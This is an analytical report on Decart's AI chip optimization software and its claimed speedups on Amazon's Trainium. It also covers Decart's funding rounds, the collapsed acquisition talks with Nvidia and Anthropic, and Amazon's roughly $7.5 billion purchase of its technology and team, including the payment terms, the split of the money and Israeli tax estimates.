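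Orian said Lucy 2 ran twice as fast on Trainium2 as on the best GPUs, and that its speed doubled again with the move to Trainium3, a newer generation of Amazon's chip.

Decart did not name the GPU, but it was probably a Hopper chip, because MirageLSD had run at almost the same speed on Hopper. Nvidia introduced Hopper in 2022 and was already selling its successor, Blackwell, by the time of the test. However, Decart had tuned its software heavily for Hopper, so the GPU result came from well-optimized software.

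The two setups also seem to have differed in hourly cost. Dean claimed only twice the cost efficiency, or half the cost per frame. If Trainium produced four times as many frames at half the cost of each, its setup must have cost about twice as much per hour as the GPU setup, and would produce twice as many frames for the same money. Amazon's launch post for Trainium3 described the result as four times faster "at half the cost of GPUs", which a reader could easily take to mean four times the video for half the total cost.

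GeekRadar points out that Decart left out the resolution, the picture quality and the number of streams the chip processed together. Decart also adapted the design of its model to Trainium, so the two chips may not have run exactly the same model. The result is good evidence that Decart could make its own video model run very well on Trainium, but much weaker evidence of what another company would gain by switching.

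### The other speed and cost claims

Decart made several other claims about its software. Nobody outside Decart and Amazon seems to have published a test of these claims or the Trainium result.

| Claim | Baseline | Workload | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 times the frames on Trainium | Unnamed "top GPUs" | Lucy | Decart |
| 30 times the frames on Trainium | Undefined | Video, model not named | Decart |
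| 8 times the text speed | An "industry average" of about 200 tokens a second | AI agents | Decart |
| Costs cut more than 100 times | Not stated in the announcement | Real-time video | Decart |
| Moves between chips in weeks, not months | None published | None published | No published measurement |

The 30-fold figure may compare DOS with an unmodified model running on Amazon's standard software. If the faster version reached 100 frames a second, the baseline would have run at only about three. That speedup would help anyone who needed to run that model on Trainium, but it would show little about how DOS compares with other optimization software.

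For text, Decart gave a speed of more than 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second, while Pulse 2.0 reported "more than 1,000" for the same release. The DOS product page later listed 1,500 for gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model from OpenAI. On the same page, Decart claims responses up to three times faster than "leading systems", which it doesn't name. For a customer choosing between good suppliers, this comparison is still more useful than one with an industry average, which includes services that weren't designed to be fast.

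The hundredfold saving is harder to verify because Decart's cost figures are inconsistent. According to Contrary Research, Decart's engineers claimed to have cut the cost of generating video from hundreds or even thousands of dollars an hour to well under $0.25, a reduction of at least several hundredfold. The DOS page gives a cost of $0.01 per second, or $36 an hour, 144 times as much as $0.25. The higher figure may be a retail price, since Decart charged the same for restyling live video. For $36 to reflect a hundredfold saving, the original cost would have to be $3,600 an hour.

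A hundredfold saving is possible if the developer can change the model as well as the software. Suppose distillation cuts 40 denoising passes to 4, a smaller model halves the cost of each pass, lower precision halves it again, and better kernels make the rest 2.5 times faster. Together, these changes cut the cost by a factor of 10 × 2 × 2 × 2.5 = 100. A customer that wanted to run its own model unchanged and at full precision would get only the 2.5-fold gain from better kernels.

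The claim that DOS makes it easier for developers to switch chips has the least evidence. The Wall Street Journal reported it, as summarized by Dina (2026) in *Amazon in talks to buy Decart for about $7bn, WSJ reports*. Decart's product page makes a similar promise but doesn't say how long a switch takes. The only public timeline is for Decart's own move, which lasted from the summer of 2025 to December, covered two generations of Trainium and had help from Amazon's engineers. Decart had encouraging results well before the end, so a first working version may have taken only weeks. To support the general claim, Decart would need to show how long a customer's model took to reach a stated speed on a new chip, with and without DOS.

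### What else a customer could use in 2026

Companies could speed up their models without licensing DOS. XLA, Google's compiler for TPUs, fuses operations automatically, and Google Cloud supplies hand-written kernels for cases where that isn't enough. *Building production AI on Cloud TPUs with JAX* describes Google Cloud's toolkit for TPU customers, which also includes software for using lower-precision numbers and finding bottlenecks.

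Amazon's tools were weaker than Nvidia's but improving quickly. *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (Amazon Science, October 2026) described software that runs models written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework, directly on Trainium. In *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) liked using TorchNeuron but hit a couple of bugs and judged it far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA.

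The same research firm, SemiAnalysis, then tested how well Trainium3 runs language models. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) replayed real coding-agent sessions on a Trainium3 server with vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models. At every response speed they tested, Trainium3 produced more output per dollar than any other accelerator except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Amazon's engineers helped check the experiments, so the test was not fully independent, but it still suggests that a customer running ordinary language models could do well on Trainium with open-source software. Live video differs because a model has to finish every frame on time and may serve only one viewer.

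Other suppliers also offered software for several kinds of chip. Modular, a startup, had released more than 750,000 lines of open-source kernel code by 2026, and claimed to run one image generator three to four times faster than a common open-source library. Yotta Labs claims a 2.09-fold speed-up on Trainium in *Kernel-level inference optimization across NVIDIA, AMD, and AWS Trainium*. Like Decart's, these speed-ups are the vendors' own figures, and each company chose its own baseline.

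*MPK*, a paper presented in 2026, describes a system that also automates mega-kernels, turning a model that runs on several GPUs into a single mega-kernel without hand-written code. The system breaks the model into small tasks for the individual units of the GPU, records which tasks depend on which, and starts each one when its inputs are ready. Decart had presented mega-kernels as one of its main techniques only a year earlier.

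AI agents could be a bigger threat to hand-tuning. The typical system starts with a working kernel and asks a language model for a faster version. It compiles the new code, checks that the output is still correct, times it, and repeats the process with the best versions. *Kernel Smith*, from 2026, describes a language model trained to make GPU kernels faster. *AccelOpt* applies the same approach to Trainium and keeps a record of which changes sped up earlier kernels, so that human experts don't have to supply the optimizations.

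Hong, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *Speeding up NKI (AWS Trainium) kernels with Autocomp*, reported speeds up to 17 times those of Amazon's own optimized sample kernels. They tested single kernels on the first generation of Trainium. A model runs many kernels, so speeding up one of them speeds up the whole model far less. The result also shows that a chip maker's sample code can be poor, so when a company reports a large gain over an unnamed baseline, the baseline may have been slow.

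Amazon has since made similar tools available to customers. AWS's *Stop hand-tuning kernels* announces AI agents that write, debug and profile Trainium kernels, meant to let a developer who knows one kind of chip learn another in days instead of months. If the agents work as intended, they would replace much of what DOS offered on Trainium.

### How long the advantage could last

Tuned kernels go out of date quickly. According to PyTorch, the best kernel depends on the model, the sizes of its arrays, the number format and the chip generation. AWS says Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, will have five times the memory bandwidth of Trainium3 and ten times its speed with 4-bit numbers. A kernel will then have to do twice as many 4-bit calculations for each byte it reads from memory to keep the chip busy, so Decart's engineers would probably need to redo much of their tuning.

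Each new chip creates more optimization work and gives an advantage to whoever can tune it first. Decart was among the first companies to do so on Trainium3. Its more durable asset was probably a team that could measure an unfamiliar chip and redesign a model around it within a few months, along with any tools it had built to speed that up.

In 2024 Dean Leitersdorf expected most of the industry to catch up with Decart's optimization software in a year or two. That forecast looks about right for ordinary language models. Decart's lead probably lasted longer in live video, where it had fewer competitors and the model's design mattered as much as the kernels. But JD.com's release of a live editing model with its code suggests that the lead was shrinking there too. AI agents will probably shorten such leads further, although a team that already knows the hardware can use the same agents to stay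 ahead.

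## Funding rounds and takeover bids, 2024 to November 2026

Decart raised $453 million in four rounds, the last of them six months before Amazon announced the purchase.

| Announced | Sum | Lead investor | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $21 million | Zeev Ventures | Probably $100–150 million |
| December 2024 | $32 million | Probably Benchmark | About $500 million |
| August 2025 | $100 million | Unclear | $3.1 billion |
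| May 2026 | $300 million | Radical Ventures | Nearly $4 billion |

The sums of the rounds match the totals reported in the press. זהוראי writes that Decart had raised $53 million by early 2025, which is the $21 million that CTech reported at the launch plus $32 million. i24NEWS's *Amazon buys Decart's chip optimization technology for $7.5 billion* (2026) gives "more than $450 million" for all the rounds. Some other reports give more than $400 million, which is also true but less exact.

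The lead investors are harder to establish. According to זהוראי, the early backers were Benchmark, Sequoia Capital and Zeev Ventures, and Zeev led the first round. Headlines already named Sequoia in October 2024, so Benchmark probably joined in the December round. Globes' *Anthropic decides against $6b Decart acquisition* (2026) names Nvidia as the lead investor in the May 2026 round. The Straits Times' *Amazon in talks to buy AI start-up Decart for around US$7 billion* (2026), a Reuters story, names Radical Ventures as the lead and describes Nvidia as a new investor. זהוראי agrees with Reuters, and Globes probably named Nvidia because it was the best-known investor.

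### The valuations

In September 2026, גלעד (2026) wrote in *בחרו באנתרופיק* that Decart's value had risen 40-fold in less than two years. From that, the first-round valuation can be estimated at $100 million if the end point was the $4 billion valuation in May, or $150 million if it was the $6 billion that Anthropic discussed paying.

The other way is to work back from who owns the shares. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) puts the holding of the founders and employees at about 70%. A valuation normally includes the money just raised, so the investors in each later round bought these shares of the company:

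- December 2024: 32 ÷ 500 = 6.4%
- August 2025: 100 ÷ 3,100 = 3.2%
- May 2026: 300 ÷ 4,000 = 7.5%

After those three rounds, earlier shareholders kept 83.8% of their previous stakes (0.936 × 0.968 × 0.925). To end up with 70%, the founders and employees must have held about 83.5% after the first round. The first investors therefore bought about 16.5% for $21 million, which implies a valuation of about $127 million. This assumes that the founders and employees sold no shares, but the result falls within the range implied by the 40-fold figure.

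The valuation then rose sixfold in the eight months to August 2025, reaching $3.1 billion when Decart had just released Mirage. It rose much more slowly over the next nine months, to $4 billion. About $300 million of that increase was the new cash investors put in, so they valued the existing business at about $3.7 billion, 19% more than in August.

The Wall Street Journal reported the May valuation of $4 billion, citing PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies. זהוראי also gives that figure, but elsewhere in the same article it gives the August 2025 valuation of $3.1 billion as the May one. This looks like a mistake, and it explains why the article says Amazon paid more than double the last valuation. The reported price of $7.5 billion is 88% more than $4 billion.

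### Revenue, customers and staff

The only public figures for Decart's revenue cover its first year, and they conflict, though investors in the later rounds may have seen its accounts. Dina (2026), in *Amazon in talks to buy AI chip software startup Decart*, noted in October 2026 that the company had still not disclosed its revenue. If revenue had reached $75 million a year by then, which would be a lot for a company of its size, Amazon's $7.5 billion price would be 100 times revenue.

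Decart's early customers remain unnamed, though זהוראי calls them giants. It is also unclear whether Amazon, a partner from 2025, paid for Decart's work or only supplied chips and engineers.

Decart had 25 employees at its launch in October 2024 and about 100 by the autumn of 2026. i24NEWS gives the figure of 100 for the whole company, but Globes' *Due diligence and move to US derailed Decart acquisition* (2026) gives it for the Israeli development center alone, so the total with the San Francisco office may be somewhat higher. On these figures, the company's price per employee rose from about $5 million at the launch to about $75 million at the sale. Headcount at the three funding rounds in between is uncertain.

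### The sale, month by month

Between May and early August, Nvidia held the first serious talks about buying Decart, soon after investing in it. The price Nvidia offered is not public, but Globes reported in September that it was higher than Anthropic's, which would mean more than about $6 billion.

On 10 August, the Israeli business paper Calcalist revealed that Decart was negotiating a sale. According to NEWSru.co.il's summary of the story, *"Калькалист": израильский стартап Decart отказал NVIDIA ради "более крупного инвестора"* (2026), Decart had turned down Nvidia in favor of a larger, unnamed party, at a price of $6–7 billion. The same morning, Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) still listed Nvidia as a possible buyer and gave a lower price of $5 billion. That figure does not fit Globes' later account of a higher Nvidia bid, so it was probably out of date or wrong.

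In mid-August, Bloomberg identified the other party as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Anthropic is reportedly in talks to buy Decart for $6bn* (Dina, 2026) described the deal as Anthropic's largest yet and as a bet on efficiency rather than scale. On 24 August, *Israeli AI Startup Decart Nears $7 Billion Sale to Anthropic* (The Jewish Press, 2026) put the price at $7 billion, but nearly all other accounts of the Anthropic talks put it at $6 billion.

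Simply Wall St's *Amazon.com (AMZN) Is Reportedly Weighing A Bid For Decart AI* (2026), a stock commentary from 14 August, mentions, without identifying its source, interest in Decart from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Nebius, which runs data centers. In November, שחף and ליאור (2026), in *"וואו" של מאסק ו-7.5 מיליארד מאמזון*, cited various reports for a list of bidders that also included Google. They recalled that Musk had once responded "wow" to a demonstration of Decart's video model. These reports don't prove that SpaceX, Nebius or Google made a firm offer, and any prices they named are unknown.

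If the August commentary is right, Amazon was considering a bid more than three weeks before the Anthropic deal collapsed.

It also says Nvidia left the talks, whereas according to the Israeli reports Decart turned Nvidia down. Calcalist reporters חזני and שולמן (2026) write in *העסקה נחתמה* that Nvidia wanted to negotiate but Decart preferred Anthropic. Their version is more detailed and explains why Decart later had to ask Nvidia to come back.

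Anthropic and Decart had signed a letter of intent and exchanged drafts of a contract, and Anthropic had completed its due diligence, a buyer's examination of a company's technology, contracts and finances before signing. On the night of 7 September, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had withdrawn. Because the two had not signed a final agreement, Anthropic owed Decart no compensation.

Neither Anthropic nor Decart would comment, according to Colliander (2026) in *Anthropic hoppar av miljardaffären med startup*. One of Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might still work together, and Globes suggested that Anthropic could become a customer or an investor.

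Decart went back to Nvidia, which refused to reopen the talks. Nvidia had just completed its $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available AI models, and Globes doubted that it could make another acquisition at Decart's price. Gilad warned that Decart might struggle to find any new buyer.

Talks with Amazon came next. According to חזני and שולמן, Amazon responded favorably to the proposal, which suggests that Decart approached Amazon. Globes later reported that the negotiations lasted two months, so they probably began in the second half of September.

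**October.** An undated video caption on the i24NEWS site puts the price of a possible sale to Amazon at $5.5 billion "after Anthropic walked away". The caption probably dates from September or early October, before the higher figures appeared, but it is weak evidence of Amazon's first offer.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 11 October that Amazon was discussing buying Decart for about $7 billion and that a deal could come soon, unless the talks failed or another buyer appeared. *Amazon in talks to buy Israel's Decart at $7b valuation* (Globes, 2026) put this price 75% above the May valuation. The next day, גלעד (2026) wrote in *עסקת הענק שגרמה לאמזון להאיץ את המו"מ עם החברה הישראלית* that Amazon had sped up the talks after Nvidia made a very large deal with AMD, another chip maker.

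The agreement took another six weeks. On 19 November, Globes' *Amazon nears deal to buy Decart for over $7b* (2026) reported that the talks, led by Nafea Bshara, an Israeli vice president in Amazon's chip business, were close to a conclusion. The companies signed on the night of 22 November, and Amazon announced the purchase the next day. It did not disclose the price, which press reports put at $7.5 billion or slightly more.

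### Why Anthropic withdrew

Nobody has established the reason. Neither Anthropic nor Decart has given one, and the explanations in the press come from people who had an interest in the matter or were guessing.

Anthropic may have been disappointed by what it found. According to Globes, Bloomberg speculated that Decart's technology had impressed Anthropic less on closer inspection, or that Anthropic had decided it could build something similar or buy it elsewhere for less. Decart's business might also have been too small and have changed direction too often. Globes blames due diligence outright in its headline, but names no defect that Anthropic found.

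People close to Decart gave Globes a different account. They said Anthropic liked the technology but wanted to move the center of operations to San Francisco, and the founders refused to leave Tel Aviv. About 100 employees would have had to relocate under individual agreements, and Anthropic may have wanted the intellectual property moved as well. Dina later repeated the founders' refusal as fact. It may well be true, but it is also the explanation least damaging to a company looking for another buyer.

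The third explanation is Anthropic's planned IPO. Globes reported that Anthropic hoped to list within weeks at a value of $2 trillion, and that people in the market thought it was wary of making such a large acquisition just beforehand. Both sides might also have preferred to see how investors valued Anthropic's shares before agreeing on a price to be paid in them.

The timing somewhat favors the first explanation. When Anthropic signed the letter of intent, it already knew about its own listing and Decart's Tel Aviv office, but not what due diligence would find. But a general demand to move staff can look acceptable in a letter of intent and become a serious problem once lawyers put names and dates in a contract. A tolerable risk can also become unacceptable as a listing approaches.

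Amazon and Anthropic could have examined the same software and reasonably valued it differently, so Amazon's later purchase does not show that Anthropic misjudged the technology. Decart's best-documented results were in live video and on Trainium, which mattered directly to Amazon. Anthropic sells language models, for which good optimization software was already available elsewhere.

### Anthropic's shares or Amazon's staged payment

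After the sale, גלעד (2026) compared the two deals from the founders' point of view in *אמזון או אנתרופיק*. He found that the gap between them had narrowed, but they still differed significantly in when the money would arrive and what they required of employees.

| | Anthropic | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Reported price | About $6 billion | About $7.5 billion |
| Form of payment | Shares in a private company about to list | Cash and Amazon shares, according to most reports |
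| When founders could have the money | After the listing | In stages over five years, most of it late |
| Main condition | Moving much of the team to San Francisco | Founders stay five years and the business meets targets |
| Outcome | Withdrawn after due diligence | Signed |

The Anthropic shares in the deal could have become worth much more than $6 billion. The valuation the deal would have used for them is unknown, but if it had been $1.5 trillion and Anthropic had then listed at the $2 trillion it wanted, the shares would have been worth $8 billion. Decart's founders had earlier turned down a higher bid from Nvidia, which makes sense if they expected such a gain. Globes gives Anthropic's coming listing as their reason.

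They would also have taken on more risk. A 20% fall would have cut $6 billion to $4.8 billion. They might have had to wait to sell, since companies usually bar existing shareholders from doing so for several months after a listing. In September Globes expected Anthropic to list within weeks, but by mid-October the target had slipped to before Thanksgiving, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

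Amazon's offer has a higher price but a slower payment. Suppose it paid the $7.5 billion in five equal installments of $1.5 billion, at the end of each year. For a seller who could earn 10% a year on the money elsewhere, those installments would be worth this much today:

1.5 ÷ 1.1 + 1.5 ÷ 1.1² + 1.5 ÷ 1.1³ + 1.5 ÷ 1.1⁴ + 1.5 ÷ 1.1⁵ = $5.7 billion

That is slightly less than Anthropic's $6 billion. Payments weighted toward the later years would be worth even less. The schedule is not public and may apply only to the founders. Any part paid in a fixed number of Amazon shares would rise and fall with the share price. Still, the example shows that the $1.5 billion difference between the headline prices could easily disappear.

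Amazon was probably still the better buyer for a founder who wanted to stay in Tel Aviv. Its chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, began as an Israeli startup, and an Israeli executive led the negotiations. But the founders never had offers from Amazon and Anthropic at the same time. They had chosen Anthropic over Nvidia, and talks with Anthropic had been over for more than two months by the time Amazon's terms were ready.

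### Why the price nearly doubled in six months

Decart announced no revenue between May and November that could account for an 88% increase. Its main new products in those months were Oasis 3 and Lucy 2.5, and Amazon was mostly interested in their underlying software.

Competition is the obvious explanation, and it probably mattered a lot in August. Nvidia and Anthropic had each been willing to discuss $6 billion or more, which gave Decart a reference point for negotiating with any later buyer. Decart had also raised $300 million in May and had only about 100 employees to pay, so it was presumably under little pressure to accept a low offer.

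But competition explains the autumn price increase less well. After Nvidia refused to return, no report identified a second company in active talks, yet the reported price rose from $7 billion in October to $7.5 billion in November, and it may have been $5.5 billion before that. In a bidding war, the price should have weakened as bidders left.

Amazon may have worried that a rival would bid for Decart, which had spent more than a year tuning models for Trainium. If Nvidia or Google had bought the company, Amazon would have lost that work and a competitor would have gained engineers who knew Amazon's chips well. גלעד's report that the Nvidia–AMD deal led Amazon to move faster fits this explanation, though it comes from a single outlet.

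The software was also worth more to Amazon than to an ordinary investor, because Amazon could use it across its own fleet of accelerators, while an investor in May could profit only from what Decart's customers would pay. If a cloud provider spent $10 billion a year on accelerators and could do the same work with 10% fewer of them, it would save $1 billion a year and recover $7.5 billion in seven and a half years. But Amazon's own tools were improving, so some of the saving might have come without Decart.

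May's investors paid cash for shares in an existing company, whereas Amazon's price includes payment for the founders' future work, and part of it depends on their staying and meeting targets. With the equal installments above, $7.5 billion is worth $5.7 billion today, or 42% more than in May. If missed targets or departures reduce every installment by a fifth, that value falls to about $4.5 billion, only 14% more than in May.

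Those numbers are illustrative, and Amazon is buying only part of what the investors valued in May, which by itself would make the increase larger than it looks. But deferred and conditional pay could account for a large part of the increase. It would also suit a buyer that wanted the people at least as much as the code. שחף and ליאור write that Decart's engineers, many of them from Unit 8200 and used to programming close to the hardware, helped attract potential buyers. A buyer would lose much of that value if the engineers left soon after the sale.

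## What Amazon agreed to buy and how it pays

On 23 November 2026, Amazon announced that it had agreed to buy the proprietary technology behind DOS and hire Decart's three founders and their AI researchers and engineers. Amazon expects the technology to help it develop its own chips and make inference more efficient for customers, according to *Amazon, Decart'ın yapay zeka optimizasyon teknolojisini satın alıyor*, a report on the statement by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. *Amazon buys Decart’s AI tech and founders for about $7.5bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the deal told Bloomberg that Amazon was not buying Decart's AI models.

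Deutscher described the deal as a purchase of "key assets", which is more accurate than the many headlines that said Amazon was buying Decart. In an ordinary takeover, the buyer acquires a company's shares, and with them everything the company owns and owes, including its contracts, debts and lawsuits. In an asset purchase with hiring, the buyer picks the technology it wants and the shares stay with their owners. To hire the staff, it has to offer each person a job, and each can refuse or leave later. Much of the contract with Amazon seems to address that risk.

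Amazon has not said how many of Decart's roughly 100 employees will get an offer. Offers limited to "researchers and engineers" would exclude people in sales, marketing or administration.

### The price

Amazon did not disclose the price, and press reports of it differ slightly. Bloomberg's source put it at about $7.5 billion, while חזני and שולמן reported $7.5 billion. Globes reported more than $7.5 billion, as did Maariv's *שלושה צעירים מ-8200 בדרך להפוך למיליארדרים*. The Yeshiva World's *$7.5 BILLION DEAL*, a summary of the Israeli financial press, gives "up to $7.5 billion".

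These versions can be reconciled. If part of the money depends on future events, $7.5 billion can be the most that Amazon would pay, which would make "up to" correct. "More than" might include something extra, such as new share grants for the staff, but any excess is probably small. Globes itself calculates the founders' 64% as $4.8 billion, which implies a total of exactly $7.5 billion.

The reports also disagree on the form of payment. Globes describes a deal in shares, while i24NEWS, citing Calcalist, describes cash and shares in several installments. The second version is more likely, because Globes bases its own tax estimate on an all-cash payment and discusses what would happen if the founders chose to take part of it in shares. They would not have that choice in an all-share deal. The investors may get cash and the founders mostly shares, since Amazon has no reason to tie the investors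 to its future, but no report confirms this.

### Five years to collect

According to Globes, the founders committed to staying at Amazon for five years and will receive most of their money in the later years. The payment also depends on meeting targets over the same period. These terms protect Amazon if a founder leaves or the technology disappoints.

The exact schedule is not public. Suppose a founder's share is $1.6 billion, a third of $4.8 billion, and Amazon pays 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40% of it at the end of each year:

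| End of year | Paid that year | Paid so far | Lost by leaving then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million | $80 million | $1,520 million |
| 2 | $160 million | $240 million | $1,360 million |
| 3 | $240 million | $480 million | $1,120 million |
| 4 | $480 million | $960 million | $640 million |
| 5 | $640 million | $1,600 million | Nothing |

A founder who left after three years would keep $480 million. With five equal installments, the same founder would keep $960 million and have much less reason to stay for the last two years.

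In an ordinary takeover, shareholders receive most of their money when the deal closes. The buyer may hold back a small part for a year or two in case it discovers undisclosed problems, and it often asks founders to stay for a few years. Globes calls five years exceptionally long, because buyers generally assume serial entrepreneurs will leave as soon as their contracts allow.

The long period suits what Amazon is buying, because tuned code goes out of date with each new chip, but a team that stays for five years will probably work on at least two more generations of chips.

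Neither company has published the targets. If they concern revenue or savings, the two sides could easily disagree about whether they have been met. Once Amazon has merged DOS into its own tools, it will be hard to tell how much of an improvement came from Decart's team, Amazon's engineers or a better chip. Technical goals, such as reaching a certain utilization on a new chip by a certain date, would be easier to check.

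### Who gets the money

The founders alone hold about 64% of Decart's shares, according to Globes, which leaves about 6% for the employees and 30% for the investors. If the whole $7.5 billion goes to shareholders in those proportions, the result is simple:

| Group | Holding | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Three founders | 64% | $4.8 billion |
| About 100 employees | 6% | $450 million |
| Investors | 30% | $2.25 billion |

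The founders average $1.6 billion each, although Globes reports $1.5 billion. Their individual holdings are not public and may not be equal. Globes' Hebrew edition reports that Orian left the army only in 2026. Orian could therefore have a smaller stake than the two founders who registered the company.

גלעד (2026), in *אמזון רוכשת את דקארט וכ־100 עובדים בדרך להפוך למיליונרים*, expects about 100 employees to share the $450 million, an average of $4.5 million each. Globes' English article mentions "hundreds of employees", but the smaller number agrees with the other reports on Decart's size. Individual payouts probably vary widely, because early employees usually receive more shares, at lower prices, than those who join once the company is valuable.

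The investors would get about five times the $453 million they put in. That average combines very different results. The following table uses the valuations of the four funding rounds and reduces each stake for the new shares that Decart issued later:

| Round | Invested | Stake at the sale | Payment | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $21 million | 13.8% | $1,040 million | 49 |
| December 2024 | $32 million | 5.7% | $430 million | 13 |
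| August 2025 | $100 million | 3.0% | $224 million | 2.2 |
| May 2026 | $300 million | 7.5% | $563 million | 1.9 |

(The first row is the least certain, since it relies on an estimated valuation of $127 million.)

Investors put in two thirds of their money in May 2026, and that portion did not quite double. That would still be a quick gain if the deal closes by early 2027 and Amazon pays them then. If Amazon pays them in installments, as it does the founders, their annual return will be lower.

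The most important of several things that could change this division is whether Amazon counts some of the $7.5 billion as pay for the founders' future work. Investors have no claim on that part. If it came to $2 billion, shareholders would divide only $5.5 billion, and the investors' 30% would fall from $2.25 billion to $1.65 billion. The founders would receive $5.52 billion in all, $3.52 billion for their shares and $2 billion for staying. So even if founders and investors agree on the total price, they can have opposite interests in how much of it the contract counts as pay.

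The payout also depends on share class. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to recover their investment before other shareholders receive anything. At a price this high, they normally receive more by giving up that right and taking their percentage of the sale. Some preferred shares allow both. If Decart's do, its investors would first recover $453 million and then receive 30% of the remaining $7.05 billion, for a total of about $2.57 billion. The founders would receive nearly $300 million less.

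Every figure could rise or fall with Amazon's share price. If half of the payment is a fixed number of shares and their price falls by 20%, the deal's value drops by 10% to $6.75 billion. Missed targets would reduce it further.

In an asset purchase, the buyer normally pays the company rather than its owners. The company settles its taxes and debts and may keep some cash for its remaining business before distributing the rest. If Amazon pays this way, Decart's owners would receive less than the tables show, but they would still own whatever remains of the company.

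### Yossi Sariel's share

The Hebrew edition of Globes named Yossi Sariel among the employees who would share the $450 million. Sariel commanded Unit 8200 on 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza. The unit had not warned of the attack in time. He resigned from the army in 2024 and joined Decart in 2026.

A payout to him was bound to attract attention in a country still arguing about who was responsible for the failure. In the summary at the top of their article, שחף and ליאור also identify him by the post he held that day.

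The size of Sariel's payment is not public, and the $4.5 million average is a poor guide to it. Senior managers usually receive more than other employees, but he joined when investors had already valued Decart at $3.1 billion or more, so any shares or options he received would have had less room to rise than those of the first employees.

### The Israeli tax bill

Globes estimates that the founders could owe up to NIS 5.5 billion in tax. It uses a capital gains rate of 30% plus a surtax of 5%:

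- 35% of $4.8 billion is $1.68 billion.
- At about 3.27 shekels to the dollar, that is NIS 5.5 billion.

The founders would keep about $3.1 billion after tax. Globes says their tax is roughly half what the four founders of Wiz, the Israeli security company that Google bought, had to pay.

שחף and ליאור estimate the state's revenue from the sale at about NIS 6 billion. The difference may be the tax paid by the other employees. If they paid 25% to 30% on their $450 million, they would add about NIS 0.4 billion, bringing the total to NIS 5.9 billion. Foreign investment funds often owe Israel no tax on gains from selling startup shares, so the investors' $2.25 billion might add little. שחף and ליאור warn that the final sum depends on quite a few variables.

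The Globes tax estimate assumes that Amazon pays everything in cash. If Amazon paid partly in shares, the founders would owe tax on that part only when they sold the shares, and the amount would depend on the share price at the time of sale. Even in an all-cash deal, most of the tax revenue would reach the state late because the payments are spread over five years.

The estimate also treats the deal as a sale of the founders' shares. Payments that depend on continued work can count as wages, which Israel taxes at a top rate of about 50%. If that rate applied to all of the $4.8 billion, the founders' tax would rise to $2.4 billion, or NIS 7.8 billion. If Amazon pays Decart rather than its owners, the company could owe corporate tax before distributing anything. The Israeli rate is normally 23%, but lower for some technology companies. Founders and buyers usually ask the tax authority for a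 ruling in advance, but no report mentions one for this deal.

### Why Amazon wanted the team

Amazon is making the purchase through Annapurna Labs and will use the technology in Trainium and in Inferentia, an older line of Amazon chips for inference. Annapurna, which Amazon bought for $375 million about a decade ago, first designed processors for Amazon's cloud and later moved to AI. *Inside Amazon’s stealthy chip lab powering its $8 billion AI bet* (Goldman, 2025) described it as the laboratory behind Amazon's investment in Anthropic.

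Nafea Bshara, who led the talks for Amazon, heads engineering at Annapurna, the Israeli chip company he co-founded and sold to Amazon. He was still there more than ten years later, and that experience may have made him more confident than most buyers that founders would stay. He also knew Decart's work directly, since its engineers had been optimizing models for Annapurna's chips since 2025.

Peter DeSantis runs an organization that Amazon created to bring together its work on chips, quantum computing and its own AI models, the Nova family. He could use Decart's engineers to make Amazon's Trainium chips attractive to customers and to reduce what Amazon spends on running its own models. In his statement on the deal, quoted by i24NEWS, he mentions better reinforcement learning as well as faster inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the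 results, so faster inference speeds up training too.

Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its cloud, which makes software more urgent. Peddie (2026) writes in *Amazon buys Decart to tune Trainium* that ease of use matters more once the chips leave Amazon's own data centers. In its cloud, Amazon can spare most customers from dealing with the chip directly. Amazon (2025) said that Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, was already running on Trainium3, and Bedrock customers never have to write a kernel. A company that installs Trainium in its own building has to get its models working there with less help from Amazon's engineers.

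Nvidia's advantage with developers is greatest among such customers. Their engineers already know CUDA, and their models already run on Nvidia's chips. Suppose moving a company's models to Trainium costs $4 million in engineering and cuts its chip bill by 30%. A company that spends $20 million a year on chips saves $6 million a year and recovers the cost in eight months. One that spends $2 million saves only $600,000 a year and needs almost seven years, by which time the chips are obsolete. If software reduced the engineering cost to $400,000, the smaller company would also break even in eight months.

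This helps explain why Trainium's best-known customer is so large. Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. Amazon says engineers at Anthropic and Annapurna talk almost every day, about everything from low-level optimization to the design of future chips. Few companies could put in that much effort. Decart's promise to make switching easy is largely untested, but it would be worth a great deal to Amazon if it held for ordinary customers.

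Anthropic could also benefit from the purchase, since it may now get some of the Decart team's improvements through Trainium without paying for the company.

### Doubts about the price

Amazon is paying 20 times as much for Decart's technology and team as it paid for Annapurna, whose engineers later designed Trainium. The comparison is a little unfair because prices for AI companies have risen enormously since the Annapurna deal. Peake mentions that Nvidia spent $20 billion to absorb the team and technology of Groq, a startup that designs inference chips. But Groq had its own chip in use, and the price Nvidia paid does not prove that Amazon's is sensible.

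As Decart's partner, Amazon arguably already had much of what it wanted. It could presumably have paid for a license and more of the engineers' time for a fraction of $7.5 billion, though a rival might then have bought the company.

The possible gain is also limited where chip utilization is already high. Decart exceeded 80% utilization with a video model on Trainium3, so full utilization would make that model at most 25% faster (100 ÷ 80 = 1.25) unless Decart also redesigned it. Amazon has to find larger gains in other models, mainly language models, for which good open-source software already exists.

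Whether the price makes sense therefore depends on how many chips the improvements reach. Spread over a million Trainium chips, $7.5 billion is $7,500 per chip. If we assume that buying and running a chip costs $30,000 over its life (Amazon does not publish its costs), the software has to raise each chip's output by 25% to pay for itself. Over five million chips, a 5% gain is enough. A 25% gain across every kind of model would be remarkable, while 5% seems achievable for a good team. Amazon needs Trainium to grow a lot for the purchase to pay off through efficiency alone.

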